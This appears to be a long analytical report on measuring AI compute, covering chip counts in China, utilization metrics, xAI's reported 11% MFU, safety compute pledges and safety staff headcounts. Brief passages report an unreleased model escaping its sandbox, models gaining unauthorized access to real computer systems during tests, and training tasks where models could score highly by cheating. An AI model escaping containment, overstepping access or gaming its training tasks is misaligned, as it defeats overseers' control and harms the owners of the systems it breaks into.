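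The two figures still measure slightly different things. ChinaTalk counts all chips that reached Chinese customers, including any that have burned out or are still in boxes. The official total covers computing capacity in China at the end of 2025, though the government may not have checked that every chip it included was working.

A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked from demand, estimating how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. The two writers independently arrived at about 2.8 million and compared results only after they had finished.

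The agreement is encouraging but proves less than it seems to. Any demand-side estimate has to assume how efficiently the chips run. If the models need a steady 400 exaFLOPS of useful FP16 arithmetic, that takes about a million H100s running at 40% of peak, or two million at 20%. A demand-side estimate also counts only chips in use, so if many Chinese chips were idle, a correct estimate would be lower than a correct count of supply. Matching totals could mean that few chips are idle or that errors cancelled out. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

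There is also disagreement about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk argues that delays in sending data between countries probably prevent Chinese companies from using them for large training runs. A reader objects in a comment under the article that distance is hardly a barrier, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data matter more. The objection seems right for a run that fits inside one foreign data center, because the chips exchange data with each other and not with computers in China. Delay would matter if a company tried to combine chips in Malaysia and China into a single run.

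### How much of China's capacity is usable

A national total also adds together sites that no one can use as a single machine. Gao counts 42 Chinese clusters of 10,000 chips or more. At the minimum size, these would hold 420,000 chips, which would provide about 10% of the official total if all were Ascend 910Bs and 26% if all matched an H100. Some clusters are surely larger, but much of the remaining capacity is probably in smaller centers.

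CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), a study by a Chinese government research institute, reports that training a large general model takes a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips. A center with a few hundred petaFLOPS, equivalent to a few hundred H100s, is enough to train or adapt small models and to run finished ones.

Several Chinese sources suggest that some of this capacity is idle. CAICT reports that the load on AI computing centers varies widely, especially at those built by local governments or state-owned companies. One aim of the industry ministry's campaign to improve computing infrastructure is to reduce overcapacity, according to the translator's note to CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*. Zheng and Mou write in *从"中国云谷"迈向"世界算谷* that Hohhot, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, still needs to improve its utilization and its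 scheduling of work across regions. These sources can justify discounting installed capacity, but none gives a utilization rate from which to calculate the discount.

*我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOPS and had 96,000 available to dispatch to users. Dividing the second official figure by the first doesn't give a utilization rate, because the second covers only the capacity the platform can allocate. A private company's cluster could be fully busy and still be outside the platform's control, so the remaining 761,000 petaFLOPS could be anything from idle to overbooked.

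The type of chip limits deployable capacity too. Chinese-made chips account for half of ChinaTalk's total for China, but Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware for more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in their data from 2017 to 2024. ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei chips to serve models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Developers often describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, and large clusters of its chips have historically run well below their peak speed.

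### Measuring useful work

Engineers calculate model FLOP utilization (MFU) for a training run like this:

MFU = (FLOP the model needs per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip)

Training a model that uses all its parameters on every token takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two are needed to run the model forward to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust each parameter.

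Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, so training takes about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s at 41% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes to the model's computation. At that rate, the cluster would process about 2.7 million tokens a second and take 65 days to get through 15 trillion tokens, compared with 27 days at peak speed.

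Companies also report other percentages that sound similar.

| Measure | What it compares | How it can rise without more useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Model FLOP utilization | Arithmetic the model needs, against peak | Staff run jobs nobody needs |
| Hardware FLOP utilization | All arithmetic the chips perform, against peak | The software repeats calculations |
| Dashboard "GPU utilization" | Time in which any program is running on the chip, against elapsed time | Programs occupy the chip while waiting for data |
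| Goodput | Time that advances the job, against elapsed time | The job runs slowly but without interruption |

Hardware FLOP utilization is higher than MFU when a training program saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The recalculation takes up to one extra forward pass. With a full extra pass, the chips do eight operations per parameter instead of six, so an MFU of 41% becomes a hardware FLOP utilization of 55%. Google's 2022 paper on the language model PaLM introduced MFU and reported an MFU of 46% and a hardware FLOP utilization of 58% for the model's training run.

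The dashboard figure can be even more misleading. It can read 100% all day while the chip uses a small part of its arithmetic capacity, because it only measures whether some program is running.

Goodput accounts for losses that MFU leaves out when it is measured only during normal running. Meta reported in the Llama 3 paper that effective training took up more than 90% of a 54-day period, despite hundreds of interruptions. At 41% MFU and 90% goodput, the cluster does useful work at 37% of its peak over the whole period, and the 65-day run takes about 72 days. If a developer has already averaged MFU over all elapsed time, including interruptions, multiplying by goodput would count those losses twice.

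### Published values

Software updates can raise MFU substantially on the same chips. In tests published in 2025, Patel and Nishball trained a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. MFU at BF16 rose from 34% with the January 2024 version to 54% with the December 2024 version. A company that installed H100s in January could therefore get over 50% more work from them by December without buying more chips.

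Measured model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for Llama 3 405B was about 54% at BF16 and 43% at FP8 on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100s. The FP8 run was faster despite its lower percentage because the FP8 peak is twice as high. It reached about 850 teraFLOPS per chip, compared with about 530 for the BF16 run. An MFU figure, like a peak speed, is therefore ambiguous unless the number format is given.

These figures are probably close to the best H100s could do at the time. Patel and Nishball used Nvidia's test scripts on Nvidia's cluster, and even large matrix multiplications alone reach only 70–75% of peak. Meta's 41% came from a full training run on a cluster seven times the size of Patel and Nishball's largest. When Meta extended Llama 3 to handle longer texts, the chips had to exchange more data, and MFU fell to 38%.

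New hardware can also start out less reliable than the hardware it replaces. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 linked chips, partly because the copper connections between the chips kept failing. They expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year. A correction measured in a system's first months is therefore likely to be too large a year later.

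### Why inference needs other measures

An efficient inference cluster can have a low MFU, because memory bandwidth usually limits a chip's speed when it generates answers. By the earlier calculation, an H100 needs about 300 simultaneous requests to use all its arithmetic capacity. With 30 requests, its MFU can't exceed about 10%, however good the software is. MFU can be higher when the chip processes a user's prompt, because it can process many tokens at once and reuse each weight for all of them.

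The operator could raise MFU by collecting more requests before processing them together, but each user might wait longer. A more useful measure is the number of tokens per second that a chip delivers at a stated response speed. The share of memory bandwidth in use shows how close the chip is to its real limit, and the cost per million tokens lets a buyer compare different chips. An operator also has to keep spare chips for busy hours, so some will be idle in the middle of the night.

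### xAI's 11 percent

In 2026, reports spread that xAI was using only 11% of its 550,000 Nvidia chips. Business Insider first reported the internal memo behind the story. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, citing a person who had seen the data in the memo, put xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) at around 11% in the preceding weeks and its fleet at "around 500,000" chips.

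Later versions changed both the number and its meaning. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* described the fleet as 550,000 H100s and H200s, of which xAI could use only 11%, "roughly the equivalent of 60,000 GPUs". But in January, ITC.ua's *Ілон Маск знову перебільшив* (2026) had quoted Epoch AI using the same number for the newer Blackwell chips planned for Colossus 2. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the type of chip affects total computing power far more than the difference between 500,000 and 550,000 chips.

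An MFU of 11% also doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were switched off. All of them could have been busy, with each doing 11% of its peak arithmetic. The figure of 60,000 is the number of chips that would do the same work at 100% MFU, which no cluster reaches. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low". Against a cluster running at 40%, the equivalent is:

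550,000 × 0.11 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 151,000 chips

With The Information's fleet of 500,000, the equivalent is about 138,000 well-run chips. On either fleet estimate, xAI was getting a little over a quarter of the work that a well-run training cluster would get from the same chips. That is a large loss, but the useful computation was still more than twice what the 60,000 in the headlines implies.

Wccftech's comparison with Meta at 43% and Google at 46% may be unfair to xAI. Meta's Llama 3 paper and Google's PaLM paper report the same figures for individual training runs. If Wccftech used those figures, it compared an average for xAI's chips over several weeks with selected runs from years earlier. Meta's and Google's averages across all their chips would be lower, because chips also sit idle between jobs and serve users.

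The Information partly blamed the uneven pace of training, in which chips run heavily for a while and then sit idle while researchers study the results. That suggests the 11% included idle time. If half of the chips were idle, the rest would have averaged 22%. The New York Times reported that Colossus used less than half its computing capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). Chips serving Grok to users would also have lowered the average, even if they were running well.

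Mixed hardware may have contributed. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips of different types, which made it poorly suited to training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In a typical large training run, each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before the next step. If half of the chips are twice as fast as the rest and all get equal shares, the fast ones wait half the time, and the cluster loses a third of its combined peak speed. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Mixing chip types slows inference much less, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Anthropic said it would use Colossus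 1 mainly to ease limits on customers' use of Claude.

xAI's closest thing to a reply was a target. It aimed to raise utilization to 50% but gave no date, according to Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization*, a digest of the coverage. That would be better than most of its rivals manage. When Musk defended xAI in May, in remarks that The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reported, he addressed the company's prospects and the rental of its chips, but not the 11%.

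A utilization target can distort the measure. Machine Heart reports that many AI laboratories run redundant or low-value training jobs so that managers won't reassign their chips. The digest is a weak source for a claim about a whole industry, but the incentive is plausible. A team can raise its MFU by training a model nobody needs, because the formula doesn't account for whether the model is useful.

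By August, Musk was judging the chips by revenue per chip. IBTimes UK reports that he threatened to dismiss employees who wasted them, while SpaceX rented capacity to Anthropic and Google. Machine Heart had described renting out the chips as a future possibility, so the 11% figure predates these deals. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that in September SpaceX planned to add 660,000 chips by the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million. Multiplying that total by 0.11 would apply a figure from xAI's earlier training to newer chips, many of which now run other companies' software.

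## Computing power and money promised to safety work

Once a company has working chips, its managers divide them among training new models, serving customers and research, including safety research. OpenAI publicly promised a percentage of its computing power to safety, and Anthropic published an estimate of the percentage its staff had used for it. Such figures mostly concern the access gap.

### What a pledge has to state

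Converting a promised percentage into chips or computing time requires knowing six things about it. One is the base, the quantity that the percentage multiplies, such as all of a company's computing power or only the part it uses for research. The base needs a date, because a fifth of the chips a company owned last summer is a different amount from a fifth of whatever it owns each summer. Another is the period, which sets how long the recipient can use its share, or by when it must receive it.

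A pledge may go to one team, several teams or outside researchers. The definition of safety work determines whether, for example, filtering a chatbot's harmful answers counts. If someone has to approve each request for chips, the recipient gets only what that person approves.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". On the six points, OpenAI committed itself to this much:

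| Term | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Base | Compute it had "secured", with no amount or unit |
| Date of the base | July 2023 ("to date") |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule |
| Recipient | The problem of superintelligence alignment. The new team was OpenAI's main bet, but it expected "many teams to contribute" |
| What counts | Making superintelligent systems follow human intent. Work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT was separate |
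| Who approves requests | Not stated |

OpenAI's pledge clearly dated the computing power from which the 20% would come, but retellings soon left out the date. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future purchases. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Even the original wording leaves some doubt about what counts as secured, since a company that has ordered chips for next year could say it has already secured them.

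OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, as both leaders left. That month, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cited about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got its chips through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

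Between budgets, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

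One source told Kahn that there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

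The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Several thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue for the team's allocation. If so, the team's access factor depended partly on his standing with colleagues, which no outsider could have estimated from the announcement.

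The New Yorker gave a second account in April 2026, reporting that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary in the technology newsletter Tech Brew.

The age of the hardware would matter if the percentage counts chips. Suppose the team gets 2% of a company's chips, all of them A100s at 0.32 H100-equivalents each, and the rest of the company's chips are H100s. The team then has about 0.65% of the company's peak computing speed. But if the 1% to 2% already measures computing power, applying this correction would count the age of the chips twice.

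### A promise to a team or to a problem

In July 2024 five US senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it planned to honor its commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked OpenAI to report the percentage going to safety research only if the answer was no. Their question referred to 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" and, like much of the press coverage, didn't give the date at which those resources were to be measured.

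Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not just for one team. His passage on the pledge gave no figure for the compute delivered so far. NDTV reported that Altman likewise posted that the 20% was for safety efforts across the entire company. He gave no date for the compute total from which the 20% would be calculated.

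The original text partly supports the reading that compute used by other teams could count toward the promise. OpenAI had promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected other teams to help. If those teams were using the compute for the same problem, a small allocation to the Superalignment team doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

But the 2024 version also widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. In 2023 OpenAI had said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT. Counting those efforts toward the 20% would let OpenAI meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing.

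The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms by delivering most of the compute in the final months. The evidence that it failed its own team is stronger. Leike wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which matches what Kahn's anonymous sources said. OpenAI apparently never told the team of any plan for a large late delivery.

### A fixed amount in a growing total

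The readings that Kahn's source described differ partly because "compute" can mean two things. If it means machines, safety research gets 20% of them for four years. If it means a fixed stock of computing time, safety research gets 20% of that stock in total, spread over four years.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing time in the first year and triples the amount every year. These figures are invented. The table shows each share as a portion of the developer's total for that year.

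| Pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Over four years, the last pledge delivers 800 units, the first delivers 80, and the two in between deliver 20 each. A reader who assumes that a pledge means a share of growing compute could therefore expect 40 times as much as the developer has promised. The developer can fully keep any of the first three pledges and still give safety less than 1% of its compute in the fourth year.

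For other growth rates, let s be the share of first-year compute that safety receives each year, and g the factor by which compute grows annually. Then:

share in year n = s ÷ gⁿ⁻¹

share over N years = N × s × (g − 1) ÷ (gᴺ − 1)

If s is 20% and compute doubles each year instead of tripling, safety's share over four years is 5.3%. If compute doesn't grow, the share stays at 20%, but the second formula can't be used because it divides zero by zero.

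A team with a shrinking share of compute can still do as much research if it experiments on small models, because twenty units do as much work in the fourth year as in the first. But a team that needs to train or modify the newest models can do less, because those models grow with the company's compute. If one training run takes a tenth of the company's fourth-year compute, it uses 270 units, more than 13 times the team's annual allowance.

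If a pledge covers a fixed set of machines, those machines also age. By 2027, chips that OpenAI had in July 2023 would be at least four years old. The complaint about the oldest hardware is therefore consistent with one literal reading of the promise, but hardly with the impression the announcement gave.

Growth also makes the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% harder to interpret. In the invented example, 5 units are 1.7% of the second year's compute, so a team with 1% to 2% of its company's current compute could be receiving an evenly spread pledge on schedule. But if the 1% to 2% refers to compute secured by July 2023, the team was getting less than half of the 5% a year that an even spread would provide.

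OpenAI's plan gave it a technical reason to deliver the compute late. It intended to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so it would need most of the chips at the end. Researchers would still need enough chips early on to build the automated researcher, however, and outsiders can't tell whether the rest are coming late or not at all until the period covered by the promise is nearly over.

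### Shares in use

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, includes compute allocation as one of three measurements. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI systems accounted for about 12%.

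This 6% and OpenAI's 20% are shares of different totals, so they don't show that Anthropic gives safety less. Anthropic's figure is a share of the compute it used for research and development in one week of 2026, while OpenAI's is a share of all the compute it had secured by a date in 2023. If research and development took half of Anthropic's total compute, safety would get 3% of the total. In the invented example, 20 units a year falls below 3% of the total by the third year.

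A single week is also a short sample. Suppose safety teams use 6 of the 100 units of computing power that go to research, and the company then adds a 50-unit training run to that total. Safety's share falls to 4%, although its teams still use 6 units. A year of weekly figures, in both percentages and absolute amounts, would show whether safety research was gaining or losing resources.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. If a pause leaves chips idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises even if safety researchers receive nothing new. The deployable value increases only if managers reassign chips to those researchers.

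In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is easy to confuse with the company's 2023 pledge. Overhead is added to the original work, so if a job takes 100 units of compute and its monitoring takes 20, monitoring accounts for about 17% of the total.

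Monitoring can prevent harm, but the chips used for it aren't available for alignment research. If OpenAI monitored all its computing work with that overhead and counted monitoring as safety work, it would be devoting close to 20% of its current compute to safety without running any safety experiments. So the definition of safety work can change the result as much as the choice of base for the percentage.

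The approval process for computing power is another reason to treat a company's broad categories with care. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models were often refused credits or given too few to validate their work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research and said that foundational research still accounted for most of its compute and investment.

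Both accounts could be true, because research can take most of the compute while particular researchers go without. Chen's category is also much wider than safety, so his statement does not show what share went to safety. A partial grant of compute may be less useful than it appears. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips to produce a clear result, 500 may produce none. In that case, an access factor of 0.5 overstates what the researchers can do.

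### Minimum shares and where the compute comes from

A rule that reserves a percentage of a company's current compute for safety would prevent that share from shrinking as the company grows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful.

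In Gan's economic model, a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting the services that customers lose and the delay to each new capability. Moving compute from customers to safety does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models, and society spends longer exposed to the risk at each level of capability. Which source requires the smaller sacrifice depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid development ended.

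In Gan's model, with the baseline budget for lost services, concentrating safety research early and running it on compute diverted from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Also cutting capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point under the rules he tested. These figures depend heavily on how quickly safety research reduces risk in the model, so they are weak evidence about real probabilities. The timing result is more relevant to pledges because, in the baseline case, the effective policy delivers safety compute early rather than saving it for a fourth year.

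Gan also found that, in his model, a company loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless safety research also speeds up capabilities. Uncertainty about future methods is therefore a poor excuse for leaving the share open, but the exception matters because some safety techniques also make models more useful.

### Pledged, committed, disbursed and spent

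Money promised to safety work passes through four stages. It is pledged when a funder announces plans to give it, committed when the funder signs an agreement with a particular recipient, disbursed when the funder pays it out, and spent when the recipient uses it for salaries, chips or other costs.

Suppose a foundation pledges $100 million for safety research over five years. By the end of the first year it has signed grants worth $30 million and paid out $12 million, and the universities it funded have spent only $5 million because hiring takes time. Any of the four amounts could appear in a headline as the foundation's "funding for AI safety". A researcher applying for a grant cares about the $70 million that has no recipient yet, while someone estimating how much research the money paid for that year should start from the $5 million.

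As with data centers, the realization rate is measured only against what was due. If the foundation planned to pay out $20 million in the first year, the $12 million it paid gives a rate of 60%, not 12%.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025. This report counts it as a pledge, despite the word "commitment". The money was for health, including curing diseases, and for technical solutions for "AI resilience", which covers protecting society against risks from AI. The announcement did not divide the sum between the two areas or set a deadline, so it can't be used to estimate how much safety researchers would receive in any year.

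The foundation's wealth was mainly its stake in OpenAI, then worth about $130 billion. Its $25 billion pledge equaled 19% of that. If the stake doubled in value, the pledge would be less than 10% of it, so a fixed sum of money can shrink as a share, just as a fixed amount of compute can. If the stake lost most of its value, the foundation might be unable to pay the full sum.

Government funds tend to be much smaller but more specific. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project with £15 million and partners including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The project offered research grants of up to £1 million, so £15 million would cover 15 grants of the maximum size. A research team could plausibly estimate how many salaries that sum would cover, which it couldn't do with the foundation's $25 billion.

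The Alignment Project also offered computing credits from Amazon. A credit can only buy the provider's services, usually at prices the provider sets, and a recipient who can't use it before it expires gets nothing. Joint funds can also lead to double counting, because a company may announce its contribution and the fund may include the same money in its total. Anyone adding up the field's funding can avoid this by tracing each contribution to its final recipient and counting it once.

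## Safety headcounts and research labor

Money and computing credits produce research only when someone has the time and skill to use them. Headcounts are the usual public measure of that labor, for single companies and for the whole field. Most of them count people or full-time equivalents (FTEs), not how much research those people produce.

### From a staff list to research

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer with the 50-megawatt cluster, announces that 100 people work on AI safety. A rival wants to know how much research Larkspur does on detecting deception in its models.

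| Step | Why the number falls | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| People listed | | 100 people |
| Full-time equivalents | 40 of them work half time or stay for half the year | 80 FTE |
| Hours on the stated problem | Half the time goes to other safety topics, product launches and hiring | 40 FTE, or 72,000 hours a year |
| Skill and resources | New staff are still learning, and experiments wait for chips | the output of 30 experienced, well-equipped researchers |
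| Duplicated effort | Two teams test the same idea | less than that |

The last two steps turn hours into effective research labor. An outsider can often estimate the first two quantities from staff pages, but would need to know how people spend their days to estimate the rest.

### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety research and 100 on non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2025 he put the numbers at about 600 and 500.

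McAleese found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool. He then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn staff and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at its FTEs. His technical list had about 70 organizations. For the large developers, he tried to count only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

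Readers soon found that some of McAleese's figures were too high and others too low. He had listed one organization twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. He had listed 10 FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. He had listed 25 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

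The more serious objection was that McAleese had counted staff at AI safety organizations, while many people who do safety research work elsewhere. His method misses a professor who studies the reliability of language models without using the word "safety", and an engineer who spends one day a week on safety research. It also missed several Chinese institutes. McAleese agreed that his total was a proxy for the size of the field.

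Better coverage also explains some of the apparent growth. McAleese's 2022 work implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 work implied more than 100 for the same year. He had added organizations and started counting each one's current staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 FTEs from 2010 onward. This method overstates early headcounts and therefore understates the growth rate, which he fitted at 21% a year for technical staff. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years would be 26% a year, but that is probably too high because some of the added organizations already existed in 2022.

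Counts with a similar scope tend to agree. Hilton (2023) estimated about 400 FTEs in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. McAleese's total for 2022 was the same. Wider estimates, of a few thousand people, cover everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI, including the danger that a small group could use it to seize power.

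Counting people rather than FTEs can produce much of that difference, even when everyone agrees on the facts. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Adding them to McAleese's 1,100 brings the total above 3,000 people. If the average fellow works full time for three months, the fellows add only 500 to 625 FTEs, for a total of about 1,700. Fellows also need supervision from senior researchers, who are in short supply.

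Nobody seems to have repeated the count of the whole field in 2026; the new count for that year covers only four companies. Extrapolating McAleese's figures by one year at his own growth rates would give roughly 730 technical staff (21% growth) and 650 non-technical staff (about 30%).

### Safety staff inside the companies

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked the leading developers how many people they had working on safety. They declined to answer, so she commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. It found that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4%, worked full time on safety, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column.

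Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure from the year before. Anthropic may well have hired more safety researchers in the meantime, but the two counts also used different definitions. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone who might be making AI safe to use. Its count included security staff, people trying to keep chatbots from worsening users' psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders paid through bug bounties for reporting flaws.

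Companies also define safety work broadly. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, covers security against theft and sabotage of its models, safeguards against dangerous use, alignment, and policy. A headcount across these areas would include both an engineer who protects model files from hackers and a lobbyist in Washington. Under some definitions, it would also include someone who decides what a chatbot may say about self-harm. All of these people may reduce risk, but an estimate of how many people are working out how to align a more capable model should count only a fraction of them.

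Anthropic told the columnist that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work is part of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low. None of the three gave a better number, so the objection is hard to assess. Anthropic later described a case that supports it in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April 2026, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, for about a month. It found problems in over 10% of those in use, including tasks where a model could score highly by cheating. The people who had built the environments had to test and fix them. This was safety work, and many of the people doing it probably had no safety-related job title.

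Other public evidence has similar limits. Job advertisements show which roles a company wants to fill. Epoch AI points out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or brand new. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares publications and finds that safety's share of Anthropic's output has fallen steadily. The decline could mean that Anthropic's product teams have begun to publish more. The analysis also gives every publication the same weight, however much work went into it.

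### Departures and reassignments

A headcount can go out of date within months. Early in 2024 OpenAI had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems able to do most economically valuable work. By August about 16 were left, according to an interview with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Both leaders of the Superalignment team were among those who left.

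The fall from 30 to 16 is an estimate by Kokotajlo, a former employee who had himself left in April. OpenAI also had other people working on the safety of its current models. Some members of the disbanded team moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, so someone who counted only named safety teams would have wrongly recorded their work as lost. A real loss is also easy to overlook. If a company replaces 14 experienced researchers with 14 new graduates, its headcount doesn't change, but the new staff need training from the colleagues who stayed.

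The departure of a few people can matter for the same reason. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that in autumn 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in protest, and that OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Those four people are about 1% of the 373 that Glass.ai counted, but that share understates how hard it is to replace the person who led those reports.

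Companies can add safety labor much faster by reassigning staff than by hiring. On 31 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is more people than Glass.ai had found working on safety at the whole company. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as current, but it was part of an effort that began in early April. Each team had to meet criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

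If the 150 engineers stayed for three months on average, they supplied 450 months of work, or about 38 FTEs over a full year. Adding 150 to Anthropic's annual safety headcount would overstate their contribution by a factor of four. Researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features, so the company gave up other work.

The 150 engineers had the right skills for hardening Anthropic's own systems. Among other results, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model files and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But hardening is a different problem from alignment, and the work didn't cover every security risk. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. It acknowledged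 that the spring effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. None of the engineers' time would count as research on why a model breaks into systems it was supposed to leave alone.

### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Even when everyone on a team works on the right problem, doubling the team usually yields less than twice the progress. People repeat each other's experiments, spend more time coordinating, and have to wait for results that someone else is producing. A common way to model this is:

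effective labor = N^λ

Here N is the number of equally productive researchers, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, researchers don't reduce one another's productivity. At λ = 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies effective labor by 2^0.5, or 1.41, and doubling effective labor takes four times the staff.

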